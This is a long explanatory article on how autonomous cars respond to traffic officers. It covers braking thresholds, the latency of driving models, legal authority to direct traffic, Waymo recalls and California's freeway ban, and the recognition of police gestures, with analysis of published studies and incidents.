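Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. By then its software kept an object's earlier positions when the class changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had shortened the suppression period in stages and then removed it. The car now braked in an emergency even if it could only reduce the force of a collision. The limit on how quickly braking could change rose from 5 to 20 m/s³, so the brakes could reach 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber also put two people in each car again, with a camera that sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

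Uber reported that false alarms had not increased, but it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, stopping at 6 m/s² takes only about 10 metres, and the software has much more time to check a hazard. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, software from September 2018 correctly classified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The simulation doesn't show which change mattered most, because software that classified her correctly so early might have stopped the car even with action suppression still in place.

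Early news coverage, including Fortune (2018), relied on the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018, which differs from the final report in several ways:

| | Preliminary report | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| First detection | About 6 seconds before impact | 5.6 seconds |
| Order of classes | Unknown, vehicle, bicycle | Vehicle, then repeated changes between other, vehicle and bicycle |
| Emergency recognised | 1.3 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds |
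| Braking that counted as an emergency | Above 6.5 m/s² | Above 7 m/s² |
| Emergency braking by Uber's system | Disabled | Held back for one second, then allowed only if it would prevent the collision |
| Alert to the operator | The system was not designed to give one | Sounded 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Lighting | Not directly lit where she crossed | Enough light for the operator to see her |
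| Operator's phone | Not in use, according to the operator | Streaming video throughout the trip |

The most important difference between the preliminary and final reports is over emergency braking. The preliminary report suggests that Uber had simply turned it off, but the final report describes a filter for false alarms that used up most of the time left to stop. Even the NTSB's later *Vehicle Automation Report* is inconsistent about the first class, which is "vehicle" in the timeline but "other" elsewhere.

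### Waymo's fast and slow models

Some newer systems run a fast model and a slow one side by side, so the car can react while the slow model is still working. Waymo described its version in December 2025. The fast part, called the sensor fusion encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs a list of objects and embeddings, which are sets of numbers that can carry details the list leaves out.

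The slow part is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and adapted to driving. It uses camera images to interpret rare scenes that require general knowledge. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire but the lanes beside it are clear. The fast model might detect nothing in the way, but the slow one can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. A third component, the world decoder, uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate paths for the car.

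Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes vision-language models as "too slow for real-time control" and lacking in spatial awareness. Waymo uses them to interpret a police officer's hand signals at the scene of a collision. A separate safety layer then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. These checks could conflict with an officer's signal to drive through a red light. Waymo does not explain how the layer handles such exceptions.

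One reason for the delay is that models like Gemini generate their answers piece by piece, which makes response times long and unpredictable, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told the publication that "milliseconds really matter" when, for example, an object appears from behind a parked car. However, slides that Waymo presented at the 2026 MLSys conference list embeddings as well as text among the slow model's outputs. If the decoder uses those embeddings directly, the car can act without waiting for the text.

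Waymo has also designed a chip for the fast encoder. ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo measures the delay from the first pixel in to the embedding out, and leaves tasks that can wait longer to the vision-language model. The chip starts processing an image before the camera has finished reading it out. It can also combine several frames to remove noise, which helps at night but takes longer, so the car travels farther before it can detect anything.

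An officer's signal usually gives the car more time to respond than a child running into the road does. At 35 mph, a comfortable stop at 3 m/s² takes about 41 metres. If the slow model needs a second to interpret the signal, the car needs about 56 metres. The car can shorten this distance by slowing as soon as the fast model detects a person standing in the intersection, before the slow model has interpreted the gesture. Waymo doesn't specify in its descriptions how long its vision-language model takes or what the car does in the meantime.

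### How long driving models take

In *FlashDrive*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) timed Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA with 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The model takes in camera images, writes a short explanation of what it will do, and generates a path. This took 717 milliseconds on a powerful workstation graphics card, compared with 704 for Alpamayo 1, the 2025 version. On Jetson Thor, a compact computer for robots, Alpamayo 1.5 took almost 3.8 seconds. In *RT-VLA*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) used a data-centre graphics card to time a driving model called SimLingo and a smaller model they had trained to imitate it.

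| Model | Hardware | Time per decision | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Jetson Thor | 3,770 ms | 109 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive | Jetson Thor | 944 ms | 27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Workstation card | 717 ms | 21 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive | Workstation card | 151 ms | 4 m |
| SimLingo | Data-centre card | 1,544 ms | 45 m |
| RT-VLA with language | Data-centre card | 196 ms | 6 m |
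| RT-VLA without language | Data-centre card | 34 ms | 1 m |

The longest wait can be about twice these times. If an obstacle appears just after the model has taken in its images, the car has to finish that calculation and complete another before it can respond. The Alpamayo figures are for generating one possible path. Generating six for a planner to compare took 14.6 seconds on Jetson Thor, or 1.5 seconds with FlashDrive.

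Alpamayo uses the last four frames from each of four cameras. Three of the four were already part of the previous calculation, so FlashDrive saves time by processing only the newest. Writing the explanation was the slowest step, taking 272 of the 717 milliseconds, even though the explanation is typically only about 16 tokens (words or parts of words). To speed this up, FlashDrive has a small model draft several tokens at once and the large model check them. It also skips four of the eight steps that refine the path and stores the language model's parameters less precisely.

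These shortcuts had little effect on accuracy. The average error of a single predicted path over 6.4 seconds fell from 1.71 to 1.57 metres, while the error of the best of six paths rose from 0.77 to 0.84 metres. In 100 simulated scenes, the collision rate fell from 0.19 to 0.15. Both rates are far too high for a public road, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

### Training a small model to imitate a large one

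Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". Waymo distils its large driving models into students small enough to run on board, and only the student runs in the car. Waymo gives the onboard system the same structure as the large model so that as much ability as possible transfers.

Huang and colleagues keep the teacher fixed and adjust the student to reduce several errors at once. The student should produce a path that matches both the recorded one and the teacher's, and its internal description of the image should resemble the teacher's. They then freeze the student's driving part and train a separate language part to explain the driving.

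For language, the student learns from both the correct next word and the probability the teacher gives to each possible next word. If the teacher gives "stop", "slow" and "continue" scores of 4, 2 and 0, softmax turns these into probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. Dividing the scores by a "temperature" of 2 before applying softmax gives 67%, 24% and 9% instead, which shows the student more clearly that "slow" is a much better second choice than "continue". Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities, the same measure of difference that the planner-centred metric uses. Finally, the student writes its own explanations, and the teacher's probabilities for each word are used to correct it further.

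On 220 simulated routes, the student achieved a driving score of 85.19, compared with 85.07 for SimLingo. Without distillation, it scored 34.05. Huang and colleagues report that the student is almost 45 times as fast as SimLingo, but in that comparison SimLingo generates language and the student doesn't. A version of SimLingo without language took 41 milliseconds and scored 85.94, so most of the speedup comes from leaving out the language. The student's language part explains decisions afterwards and doesn't affect the driving, so it couldn't help a car interpret an officer's signal in time.

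A student model may not need to generate language if it has learned the teacher's reasoning. *Orion-Lite* (2026) distilled a language model with 7 billion parameters into a small driving model that uses only images, and the student outperformed its teacher on Bench2Drive, the same set of simulated routes. But an overall driving score can hide the loss of a rarely needed skill. If one route in 220 depended on an officer's signal, a student that scored zero on that route would lose less than half a point overall.

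## Recognising who and what may direct traffic

Even a model that interprets gestures instantly still has to work out whether the car must obey the person making them.

### Whose directions override the lights

The Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic*, a 1968 treaty that sets common traffic rules for its member countries, ranks the instructions a driver may receive. Traffic lights outrank priority signs, and both outrank the general rules of the road. Under Article 6, instructions from authorised officials "shall take precedence over" signs, lights, markings and traffic regulations. The same article requires officials who direct traffic to be "easily identifiable at a distance", at night as well as by day.

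The United States is not a party to the treaty, but its states have similar laws. In California, drivers must obey a traffic signal "unless otherwise directed by a police or traffic officer", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*. California Highway Patrol's *The Objectives of Traffic Direction* (2019), a guide for officers, quotes related sections of the code. One allows the highway patrol to direct traffic as conditions require in an emergency, despite the code's other provisions. Another makes it unlawful to wilfully disobey a peace officer's lawful signal, but only if the officer is in uniform.

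Some civilians may also direct traffic. California drivers must obey flaggers at highway construction sites. FindLaw's *Texas Transportation Code* adds school crossing guards and escort flaggers, who control traffic around oversize loads. The official text from the Texas Legislature allows a driver to disregard a traffic light when directed by a traffic officer, police officer or escort flagger, but doesn't mention crossing guards. Read literally, this means a crossing guard in Texas can hold a car at a green light but can't wave it through a red one.

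### What the car has to establish

Before an autonomous car follows a hand signal, it has to establish that the person is directing traffic, is authorised to do so, and is addressing that car. A pedestrian hailing a taxi isn't directing traffic, a bystander waving cars through an intersection may have no authority to do so, and a police officer may be signalling to the cross street.

Uncertainty builds up across these questions. If each of the three answers has a 90% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are right, the probability that the car has received a valid order is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

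Working out which lane an officer is signalling to can require precise measurements. Suppose an officer 30 metres away waves on the left-turn lane but holds the lane beside it. If the lanes are 3.5 metres apart, the directions from the officer to the front car in each lane differ by less than 7 degrees.

### The procedure in Toyota's patent

Delp and Caveney (2017), in *Autonomous vehicle detection of and response to traffic officer presence*, describe a procedure for answering these questions. It is the subject of US patent 9,586,585, which Toyota applied for in 2014. The car works through four steps:

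1. It detects a "traffic officer" signalling with a hand, sign, wand or flag. The term covers police officers, construction workers and crossing guards. Dead traffic lights, cones, construction equipment and school crossings help the car distinguish them from other pedestrians.
2. It uses the direction of the person's head and torso to determine whether the signal is meant for this car. If not, the car continues along its planned path.
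3. It compares the signal with a library of known signals and complies if it finds a match.
4. If it finds no match, it treats the signal as an order to stop.

In the second step, the car can't assume that an officer with their back to it is addressing someone else. Delp and Caveney show officers directing traffic behind them, with their torsos facing away from the car and their faces turned to the side.

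One example of an unrecognised signal is a crossing guard swinging a stop sign like a golf club. The car stops and can spend the next 5 or 10 seconds looking for a clearer signal, after which it may prompt the driver to take over. A robotaxi has no driver, so it would need remote assistance.

Stopping by default is sensible, but it protects the car only if the first two steps succeed. If the car fails to detect the officer, or wrongly decides that the signal is for someone else, it drives on. It also drives on if it mistakes a stop signal for a known signal to proceed. The third step needs a classifier that can output "none of these", which an ordinary softmax classifier can't do.

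Delp and Caveney suggest treating a guard's strange gesture as a stop sign or, at an intersection, as a four-way stop. This default may correctly stop the car but not keep it waiting, because a driver at a stop sign may go once the way is clear, while a driver stopped by an officer must wait for permission.

The procedure also has no separate check of authority. Anyone the car identifies as a traffic officer in the first step counts as authorised.

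### Impostors and helpful civilians

DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2022), from the French transport ministry, lists scenarios for testing whether automated vehicles obey the police. For most hand signals, the hazards include an officer in civilian clothes with an armband and a pedestrian who makes a similar gesture. A car that is strict enough about who may direct traffic to ignore the pedestrian may also ignore the plainclothes officer.

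The armband is hard to see from a distance. On the camera in the earlier debris example, an armband 10 centimetres deep is only four or five pixels high at 41 metres, roughly the distance a car needs to stop comfortably from 35 mph.

If an autonomous car obeys anyone who waves, a prankster can hold it in the street, a robber can trap its passengers, and a malicious person can send it into cross traffic. But a car that obeys only people in uniform will ignore a driver who has just climbed out of a wreck and is waving at traffic to stop, and police may not arrive for several minutes.

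The law doesn't settle whether a car should respond to a civilian directing traffic. One US city's ordinance, *Chapter 10.08*, prohibits people without official authority from directing traffic by voice or hand, so a helpful civilian may be breaking the law. But someone frantically waving at traffic to stop has probably seen a danger, so the car should slow down even if it has no legal duty to obey. The car needs legal authority to drive through a red light, so a civilian's signal isn't enough.

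Clothing provides some evidence of authority. Suppose that half the people who signal to traffic from the road are authorised, and that 90% of those wear a uniform or reflective vest, compared with 10% of the others. Seeing either one then raises the probability that the person is authorised from 50% to 90%. But anyone can buy a vest, and impostors have good reason to wear one, so the 10% figure could rise once people learn that cars rely on vests.

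A patrol car with flashing lights is harder to fake than a vest. If one is present at 60% of scenes with an authorised person and 2% of other scenes, seeing one multiplies the odds that the person is authorised by 30. Together, the car and the vest raise the probability to about 99.6%, assuming the two clues are independent.

### Why an order to stop needs less proof

Under the earlier braking rule, with F = 1 for a needless stop and M = 1,000 for a missed order, the car should stop at a green light if there is more than about a 0.1% chance that someone is ordering it to.

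For an order to drive through a red light, the costs are reversed. Let p be the probability that the order is valid and meant for this car. If the car waits and the order was valid, it causes a delay, F. If the car goes and the order was not valid, it may enter cross traffic, at a cost of M. Going is the better choice when

pF > (1 − p)M, or p > M / (F + M).

With the same penalties for error, the threshold is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. The car that was 73% sure of an order should therefore obey if the order is to stop, but not if it is to run a red light, for which even 99.6% is too low.

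This also limits how much impostors should affect the car's response to stop signals. If 99 out of 100 stop signals on a street were pranks, the 1% chance that a signal was genuine would still be ten times the threshold, so the car should stop, although it needn't stay there indefinitely. That changes if stopping is itself dangerous. If robbers were using fake signals to trap passengers, F might be 50 instead of 1, and the threshold would rise to nearly 5%.

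A car that required 99.9% certainty before passing any red light could block an intersection for a long time. It can lower that threshold, and so act on weaker evidence of authority, by making the manoeuvre safer. If its sensors show that the cross traffic has stopped and it moves forward at walking pace, M might fall to 10 and the threshold to 91%. If an ambulance is also waiting behind it, F might rise to 10 and the threshold would fall to 50%.

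### Orders given by vehicles

Vehicles can also direct traffic. The French scenarios include a police car that approaches with lights and siren and then pulls in front of the driver. A school bus signals traffic to stop with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm.

A car can recognise such an order and still disobey it. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles because cars that were stopping or had stopped for a school bus could drive on too soon. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the software had features to keep the cars from impeding buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 update changed how the software predicted what others would do. As a result, the software in some cars determined that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and they drove on while the bus was still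 signalling them to stop.

Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to this behaviour, and it updated the cars that November. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

Police cars can also direct traffic by how they move. In a traffic break, patrol cars drive slowly ahead of traffic to hold it back. On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol ran one on northbound Interstate 280 in San Francisco so officers could clear debris. A driverless Waymo car tried to get past, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. Several officers used their vehicles to block it,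 and one steered into its path.

The Waymo car then stayed behind the patrol cars with the rest of the traffic. The highway patrol described this as compliance, but staying back doesn't show that the software had recognised the order, since the patrol cars were in the way.

A planner would normally try to overtake a slow vehicle when the road ahead is clear. In a traffic break, the road is clear because the police are holding everyone back. The car can infer this from the patrol cars' flashing lights, their position across the lanes, and the other drivers staying behind them. In this case, passing the patrol cars could have taken the car towards both the debris and anyone clearing it.

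### Police tape and traffic cones

Police tape is physically harmless, like a plastic bag, but it marks an area drivers must keep out of. A car programmed to avoid only damaging collisions could therefore drive through it.

On 20 November 2026, a Waymo car entered a scene in Phoenix where police were investigating a crash that had seriously injured two people. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* reports that the car drove through the tape and got stuck in the intersection. It also includes Waymo's account, which says the empty car had already stopped when an officer strung tape from a traffic pole to the bumper of a patrol SUV. The tape came loose and fell in front of the car, which inched forward. It stopped when the officer stepped in front of it and signalled. After the officer contacted Waymo's support staff, the car backed up and left by another route.

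If Waymo's account is right, the car apparently treated the road as open once the tape was out of the way. A human driver who had watched the officer put up the tape would have known that it had fallen by accident and that the road was still closed, since the patrol SUV and the officer were still there.

Traffic cones raise a similar problem. If cones along a closed lane stand 20 metres apart, an obstacle detector can correctly report that a car has room to drive between them, but California law treats the line of cones as a barrier and prohibits drivers from crossing it.

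Waymo has issued two recalls over closed freeway lanes. The first, 26E035, covered 3,871 vehicles and followed 13 entries into construction zones. In six, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs. In the other seven, cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into an adjacent closed lane. The second, 26E086, covered 4,488 vehicles and followed 11 more entries. The dates come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Rivers and The Straits Times.

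| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car enters a construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more cars do so |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the entries and restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo's safety committee meets and restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 June | Waymo begins installing new software |
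| 25 June | Freeway trips begin to resume |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files recall 26E086 |

The first recall notice lists, as one of the causes, that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. This could explain why the cars in the Bay Area left an open lane for a closed one. A closed lane often has no traffic, so a planner that ignores the cones may choose it as the safest way around a merging truck. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that in May his Waymo car sped up as the lanes merged in a construction zone, and that police chased it.

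The June software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so this improvement may not have applied at the November traffic break.

Waymo had no final remedy for the second recall by the end of November, according to Rivers, and was keeping its driverless cars off freeways in the meantime. The same day it filed that recall, Waymo filed another over intersections where police direct traffic by hand.

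### California's freeway ban

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, concluded that Waymo's freeway service was an "imminent hazard" to public safety. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the ban followed the traffic break and an incident the day before, in which three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on US Route 101. Waymo also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets, but its cars could still use surface streets.

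Waymo pointed out that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV replied, in effect, that the incidents had recurred after Waymo's earlier fixes, in places where people were working. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* explains that to get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

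The absence of collisions is weak evidence that these entries were safe. Waymo reported none in the 11 entries behind the second recall, but even if each entry had a 24% chance of a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. The entries also came in clusters, such as the three on 9 November. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so several entries on one night may provide little more evidence than one.

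### Citing a car with no driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn. It pulled over for their flashing lights, but they couldn't issue a ticket because nobody was driving, Levenson and Rosenhall reported in The New York Times. Arizona already allowed police to cite driverless cars.

Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to an autonomous vehicle's manufacturer when they see the vehicle commit an apparent traffic violation, under the rules in California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The DMV's spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times (*Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, 2026) that the manufacturer receives the notice because the manufacturer is responsible for correcting the car's behaviour.

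The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech, and the DMV reviews the incident. The law that created the notices set no penalty for them. But if the manufacturer can't fix the problem, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit (Jacobs, *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*), which could cost the company far more than a traffic fine.

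Notices could also help fill a gap in the safety data, because they can record a disobeyed order even when nobody crashes. They will still miss many cases, since an officer busy at a crash scene may not have time to file one. They also don't count the orders that cars obeyed, so they can't provide a failure rate.

The new rules also require companies to be able to move their cars out of a designated emergency area within two minutes of receiving instructions. If the authorities send those instructions through a secure channel, the car doesn't have to recognise a uniform or interpret gestures. This would help at a long-running crash scene but not at a traffic break, because a car at 65 mph travels about 3.5 kilometres in two minutes.

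## Reading hand signals

A person authorized to direct traffic usually wants a driver to stop, go, turn, slow down or pull over. The car has to work out which from the person's arm movements, often at a distance. Most published systems do this by reducing the person to a moving stick figure.

### From camera image to command

In *Traffic Control Gesture Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz and Ulm University use the standard sequence of steps. A detector first finds the person in the camera image. A pose estimator, a neural network that locates body joints, then marks typically 17 points, including the shoulders, elbows and wrists. Another network converts these 2D positions to 3D, because an arm that points at the camera looks short in the image. Finally, a classifier identifies the gesture from the 3D positions in successive frames.

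The skeleton must look the same to the classifier whether the person is near or far. Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat (2026), in *Gesture Matters*, achieve this by measuring everything in torso lengths:

p̂ = (p − c) / s,

where p is a joint's position in the image, c is the midpoint between the hips, and s is the average distance from the shoulders to the hips. Suppose an officer's raised wrist is 84 pixels above the hips and the torso measures 42 pixels. The wrist is then at a height of 2. If the officer is twice as far away, the distances shrink to 42 and 21 pixels, and the wrist is still at 2. But a 5-pixel mistake in locating the wrist now shifts it by 0.24 torso lengths instead of 0.12, so distant gestures are harder to read.

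Classifiers handle the sequence in different ways. A recurrent network takes in one skeleton at a time and keeps a running memory, which lets it distinguish a rising hand from a falling one. A graph network treats the joints as points and the bones as links, and passes information along the links from shoulder to elbow to wrist. Holzbock, Tsaregorodtsev and colleagues (2022), in *A Spatio-Temporal Multilayer Perceptron for Gesture Recognition*, use a simpler network that alternately combines information across joints and across time. On their test car, the network classified a gesture in less than a millisecond, but the whole process took about 42 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent finding the joints.

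Finally, the gesture with the highest softmax probability becomes the command, and that probability serves as the confidence.

Because a stick figure doesn't show clothing, the same classifier can work on any officer, but the figure can't help the car decide whether the person has authority.

### How gestures differ

Chinese traffic police use eight official signals:

| Command | Left arm | Right arm |
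|---|---|---|
| Stop | Raised straight up, palm forward | At the side |
| Go straight | Held out to the side | Held out to the side, then swings to the left |
| Turn left | Swings forward and to the right | Held out in front, palm forward |
| Move up and wait to turn left | Held out low to the left, swings down | At the side |
| Turn right | Held out in front, palm forward | Swings forward and to the left |
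| Change lane | At the side | Held out in front, swings to the left |
| Slow down | At the side | Held out to the front right, palm down, swings down |
| Pull over | Raised, palm forward | Held out low in front, swings to the left |

Seven of the eight signals involve a swinging arm, so a single photograph is often not enough to identify them. "Stop" and "pull over" both use a raised left arm, and a car that classifies the signal before the right arm moves can easily confuse them. The left-turn and right-turn signals are nearly mirror images, so if the pose estimator mixes up the officer's left and right wrists, the car can mistake one for the other.

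Other countries use different signals. Wiederer and colleagues work with the German set, which is also common elsewhere in Europe and has three commands: stop, go and clear the intersection. A German officer can stop traffic by holding both arms out to the sides, but a classifier trained on Chinese police signals might well mistake this for the start of "go straight".

A gesture's meaning also depends on where the driver is. Wiederer and colleagues point out that a gesture telling drivers from one direction to stop can mean "go" to drivers on the cross street. They therefore rotate each skeleton to show it from the position of each waiting car, and label each view separately.

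Individual officers also vary in how they signal. The five people in the German study all learned the standard signals but could improvise in later recordings. They held still for 92% of their "stop" gestures, but two-thirds of their "go" gestures involved movement. Most often they waved or pointed with the right hand, but they also used the left hand or both, moving or still. The moving "go" gestures were particularly hard to distinguish from everyday movements such as scratching one's face.

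### What the training data contains

Ordinary driving datasets include thousands of pedestrians but almost no one directing traffic, so researchers usually stage the gestures. TPGR, a dataset of Chinese police gestures, consists of 21 videos of people imitating officers indoors and on pavements. Huang and colleagues criticise its labels for starting some time after the gestures do. Training on these labels penalises a model for recognising a gesture immediately, so the model learns to wait. At 35 mph, a car travels about 8 metres for every half-second the model waits.

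The German dataset, TCG, has 250 sequences totalling 140 minutes. The team couldn't obstruct a public road, so they marked out intersections with coloured discs in a closed area. The five participants wore motion-capture suits and directed imaginary cars through ten scenarios, five times each. The team deliberately included idle movements, such as rubbing hands or looking at a watch, and labelled every moment, including the transitions between gestures.

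TCG's main weakness is that its skeletons are more accurate than those a car could get from its camera. Sensors in a suit locate a wrist precisely even when it is behind the person's back, while a car would have to estimate its position from the image. The dataset contains no video, so it can't be used to test how well a pose estimator works in rain, in darkness or on someone wearing a bulky coat. It also covers only five people, too few to represent the signaling habits of a whole country's police.

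### How RSC-GestureNet works

*RSC-GestureNet* (August 2026) tests its system on CTPGesture v1, a set of videos of Chinese traffic officers, under conditions closer to driving than those in many earlier studies. The system is causal, meaning it uses only past and present frames. A classifier given a whole clip can use the end of a gesture to interpret the beginning, but a car has to decide before the gesture is over. The system makes a prediction every four frames (about 0.27 seconds) from the latest 32 frames (about 2.1 seconds), and each prediction is scored against what the officer is doing in the last frame.

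For each joint, the network receives a position, a velocity and the pose estimator's confidence. If the confidence for a wrist is low or the wrist suddenly jumps, the network gives it less weight. The network links joints along the bones, has extra links among the shoulders, elbows and wrists, and learns further links from the data. It also receives a 12-number summary of the colours around the officer. Before the researchers calibrated the system, removing the colours lowered its accuracy from 91.7% to 89.9%. It isn't obvious why colour helps to read an arm, but more of the background may be visible around an officer whose arms are spread.

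The researchers also added a penalty during training for mistaking "stop" for an order to go straight, turn or change lane. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, the largest drop of any change they tried. The penalty must have prevented other mistakes too, because "stop" makes up only 3.1% of the test, and misreading every one would have lowered accuracy by at most 3.1 points.

The system abstains when it is unsure. It issues a command only if its confidence is above a threshold and its last K decisions agree. An abstention differs from the answer "no gesture", which means the system found no command. In the main test the threshold was 0.51 and K was 1, so the agreement rule had no effect. Larger values of K made the output steadier but slower. A confidence of 51% may be enough to obey an order to stop, but it is far below the 99.9% in the earlier example of an officer waving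 a car through a red light. The planner therefore needs the probability as well as the command.

When the system abstains on the 10% of cases it is least sure about, its error rate on the cases it answers falls from 6.7% to 3.2%. This implies that about 38% of the withheld answers would have been wrong.

### How well it did

The researchers used the dataset's official split, with 16,693 windows of 32 frames for training and 16,758 for testing, and chose the thresholds without using the test videos. They ran the other classifiers in the table on the same windows. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each gesture, then averages the results, so rare gestures count as much as common ones. The delay runs from the start of a labelled command to the first correct output.

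| Classifier | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no gesture" | 56.6% | 8.0% | never responds |
| Recurrent network | 88.8% | 87.1% | 0.35 s |
| General graph network | 89.5% | 87.9% | 0.33 s |
| Graph network for police gestures (MD-GCN) | 90.1% | 88.5% | 0.26 s |
| Network of causal convolutions | 89.9% | 88.3% | 0.38 s |
| The same, calibrated | 93.0% | 91.2% | 0.21 s |
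| *RSC-GestureNet* | 93.3% | 91.7% | 0.15 s |

Calibration accounts for much of the system's lead. It adjusts the scores for each gesture so that the probabilities better match how often the classifier is right, and it can change which gesture scores highest. It raised the accuracy of the plain convolutional network by 3.1 points, to within 0.4 points of the full system. The researchers did not calibrate the two networks designed for police gestures, so the full system's 3-to-4-point lead over them is weak evidence that the rest of its design helps.

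The delay leaves out the time it takes to decode the video and find the joints. If the labels in this dataset start late, as they do in TPGR, the true delay is even longer.

The videos also seem easier than many real street scenes. The pose estimator found a person in 99.6% of the frames, even after the researchers shrank each frame to at most 320 pixels on its longer side. On the camera in the earlier examples, an officer 41 metres away would be about 71 pixels tall, but only 12 once the image was shrunk to the same size. A car would have to crop the image around the officer before shrinking it.

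Tests with degraded data gave mixed results. When the researchers disturbed the joint positions or hid the arms from the classifier, macro-F1 stayed above 90% on average. But they made these changes after the pose estimator had run. When they darkened the original video and ran the pose estimator again, macro-F1 was only 81%. With motion blur, it was 88%. These two figures are rough because they come from three 40-second excerpts, but they suggest that finding the joints at night may be a bigger problem than interpreting them.

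### Which mistakes matter

Two classifiers can have the same accuracy but very different risks. Suppose each misreads 50 of 1,000 signals, and the penalty is 1 for reading "go" as "stop" and 1,000 for reading "stop" as "go". If all of the first classifier's mistakes are needless stops, its total penalty is 50. If the second makes 45 of those mistakes but reads "stop" as "go" five times, its total is 5,045, about 100 times as high. The penalty for confusing a left turn with a right turn would usually fall in between, since the car goes the wrong way but may still have a clear path.

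The results for each gesture in the Chinese test show which kind of mistake is common:

| Command | Precision | Recall | Read as "no gesture" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 81.0% | 91.0% | 8.5% |
| Go straight | 93.5% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Turn left | 90.0% | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| Move up and wait to turn left | 90.8% | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| Turn right | 91.5% | 93.6% | 5.6% |
| Change lane | 93.5% | 88.4% | 7.8% |
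| Slow down | 89.9% | 94.0% | 6.0% |
| Pull over | 93.0% | 91.6% | 5.0% |

For every command, the system's most common mistake is to detect no gesture. Of the 513 "stop" windows, it read about 467 correctly, 44 as "no gesture" and only two or three as some other command. These figures contradict the paper's description of the remaining errors as mainly confusions between similar turning and waiting gestures.

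The paper treats it as reassuring that the system rarely mistakes "stop" for an order to move. A car that fails to detect the gesture stays put at a red light but drives on at a green one, where missing the order is as dangerous as reading it as "go". The training penalty covers only confusions with orders to move, so it does not directly discourage missing a "stop" gesture.

Many of these misses probably last only a moment. The researchers link them to times when the officer's arm is still rising or has begun to fall, and the system can correct itself a quarter of a second later. It recognised 98.8% of all commands within ten decisions, or about 2.7 seconds. But a car at 35 mph travels about 42 metres in that time, roughly the distance it needs for a comfortable stop. The test also contains little more than two minutes of the "stop" signal, which is too little to measure rare failures.

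The opposite error is to detect a command when the officer hasn't given one, for example by mistaking a scratched nose for a wave. A test can measure this error only if it includes idle movements. In the Chinese test, 57% of the windows were idle, and the system wrongly detected a command in 6.1% of those. On the street, the idle share may be much higher. If the officer were idle 95% of the time and the error rates stayed the same, 1,000 windows would produce about 58 false commands and 46 correct ones. The real proportion of false commands would probably be lower, because many of the errors occur in the transitions between gestures, and a long idle period has few transitions.

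### Gestures from pedestrians

Mahdi and colleagues sorted 180 clips of people gesturing outdoors into "stop", "go", "thank or greet" and "no gesture". From each clip they calculated 76 numbers. Most describe the average and extreme positions of the joints, and five describe how fast the hands move. They then classified the clips with a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees.

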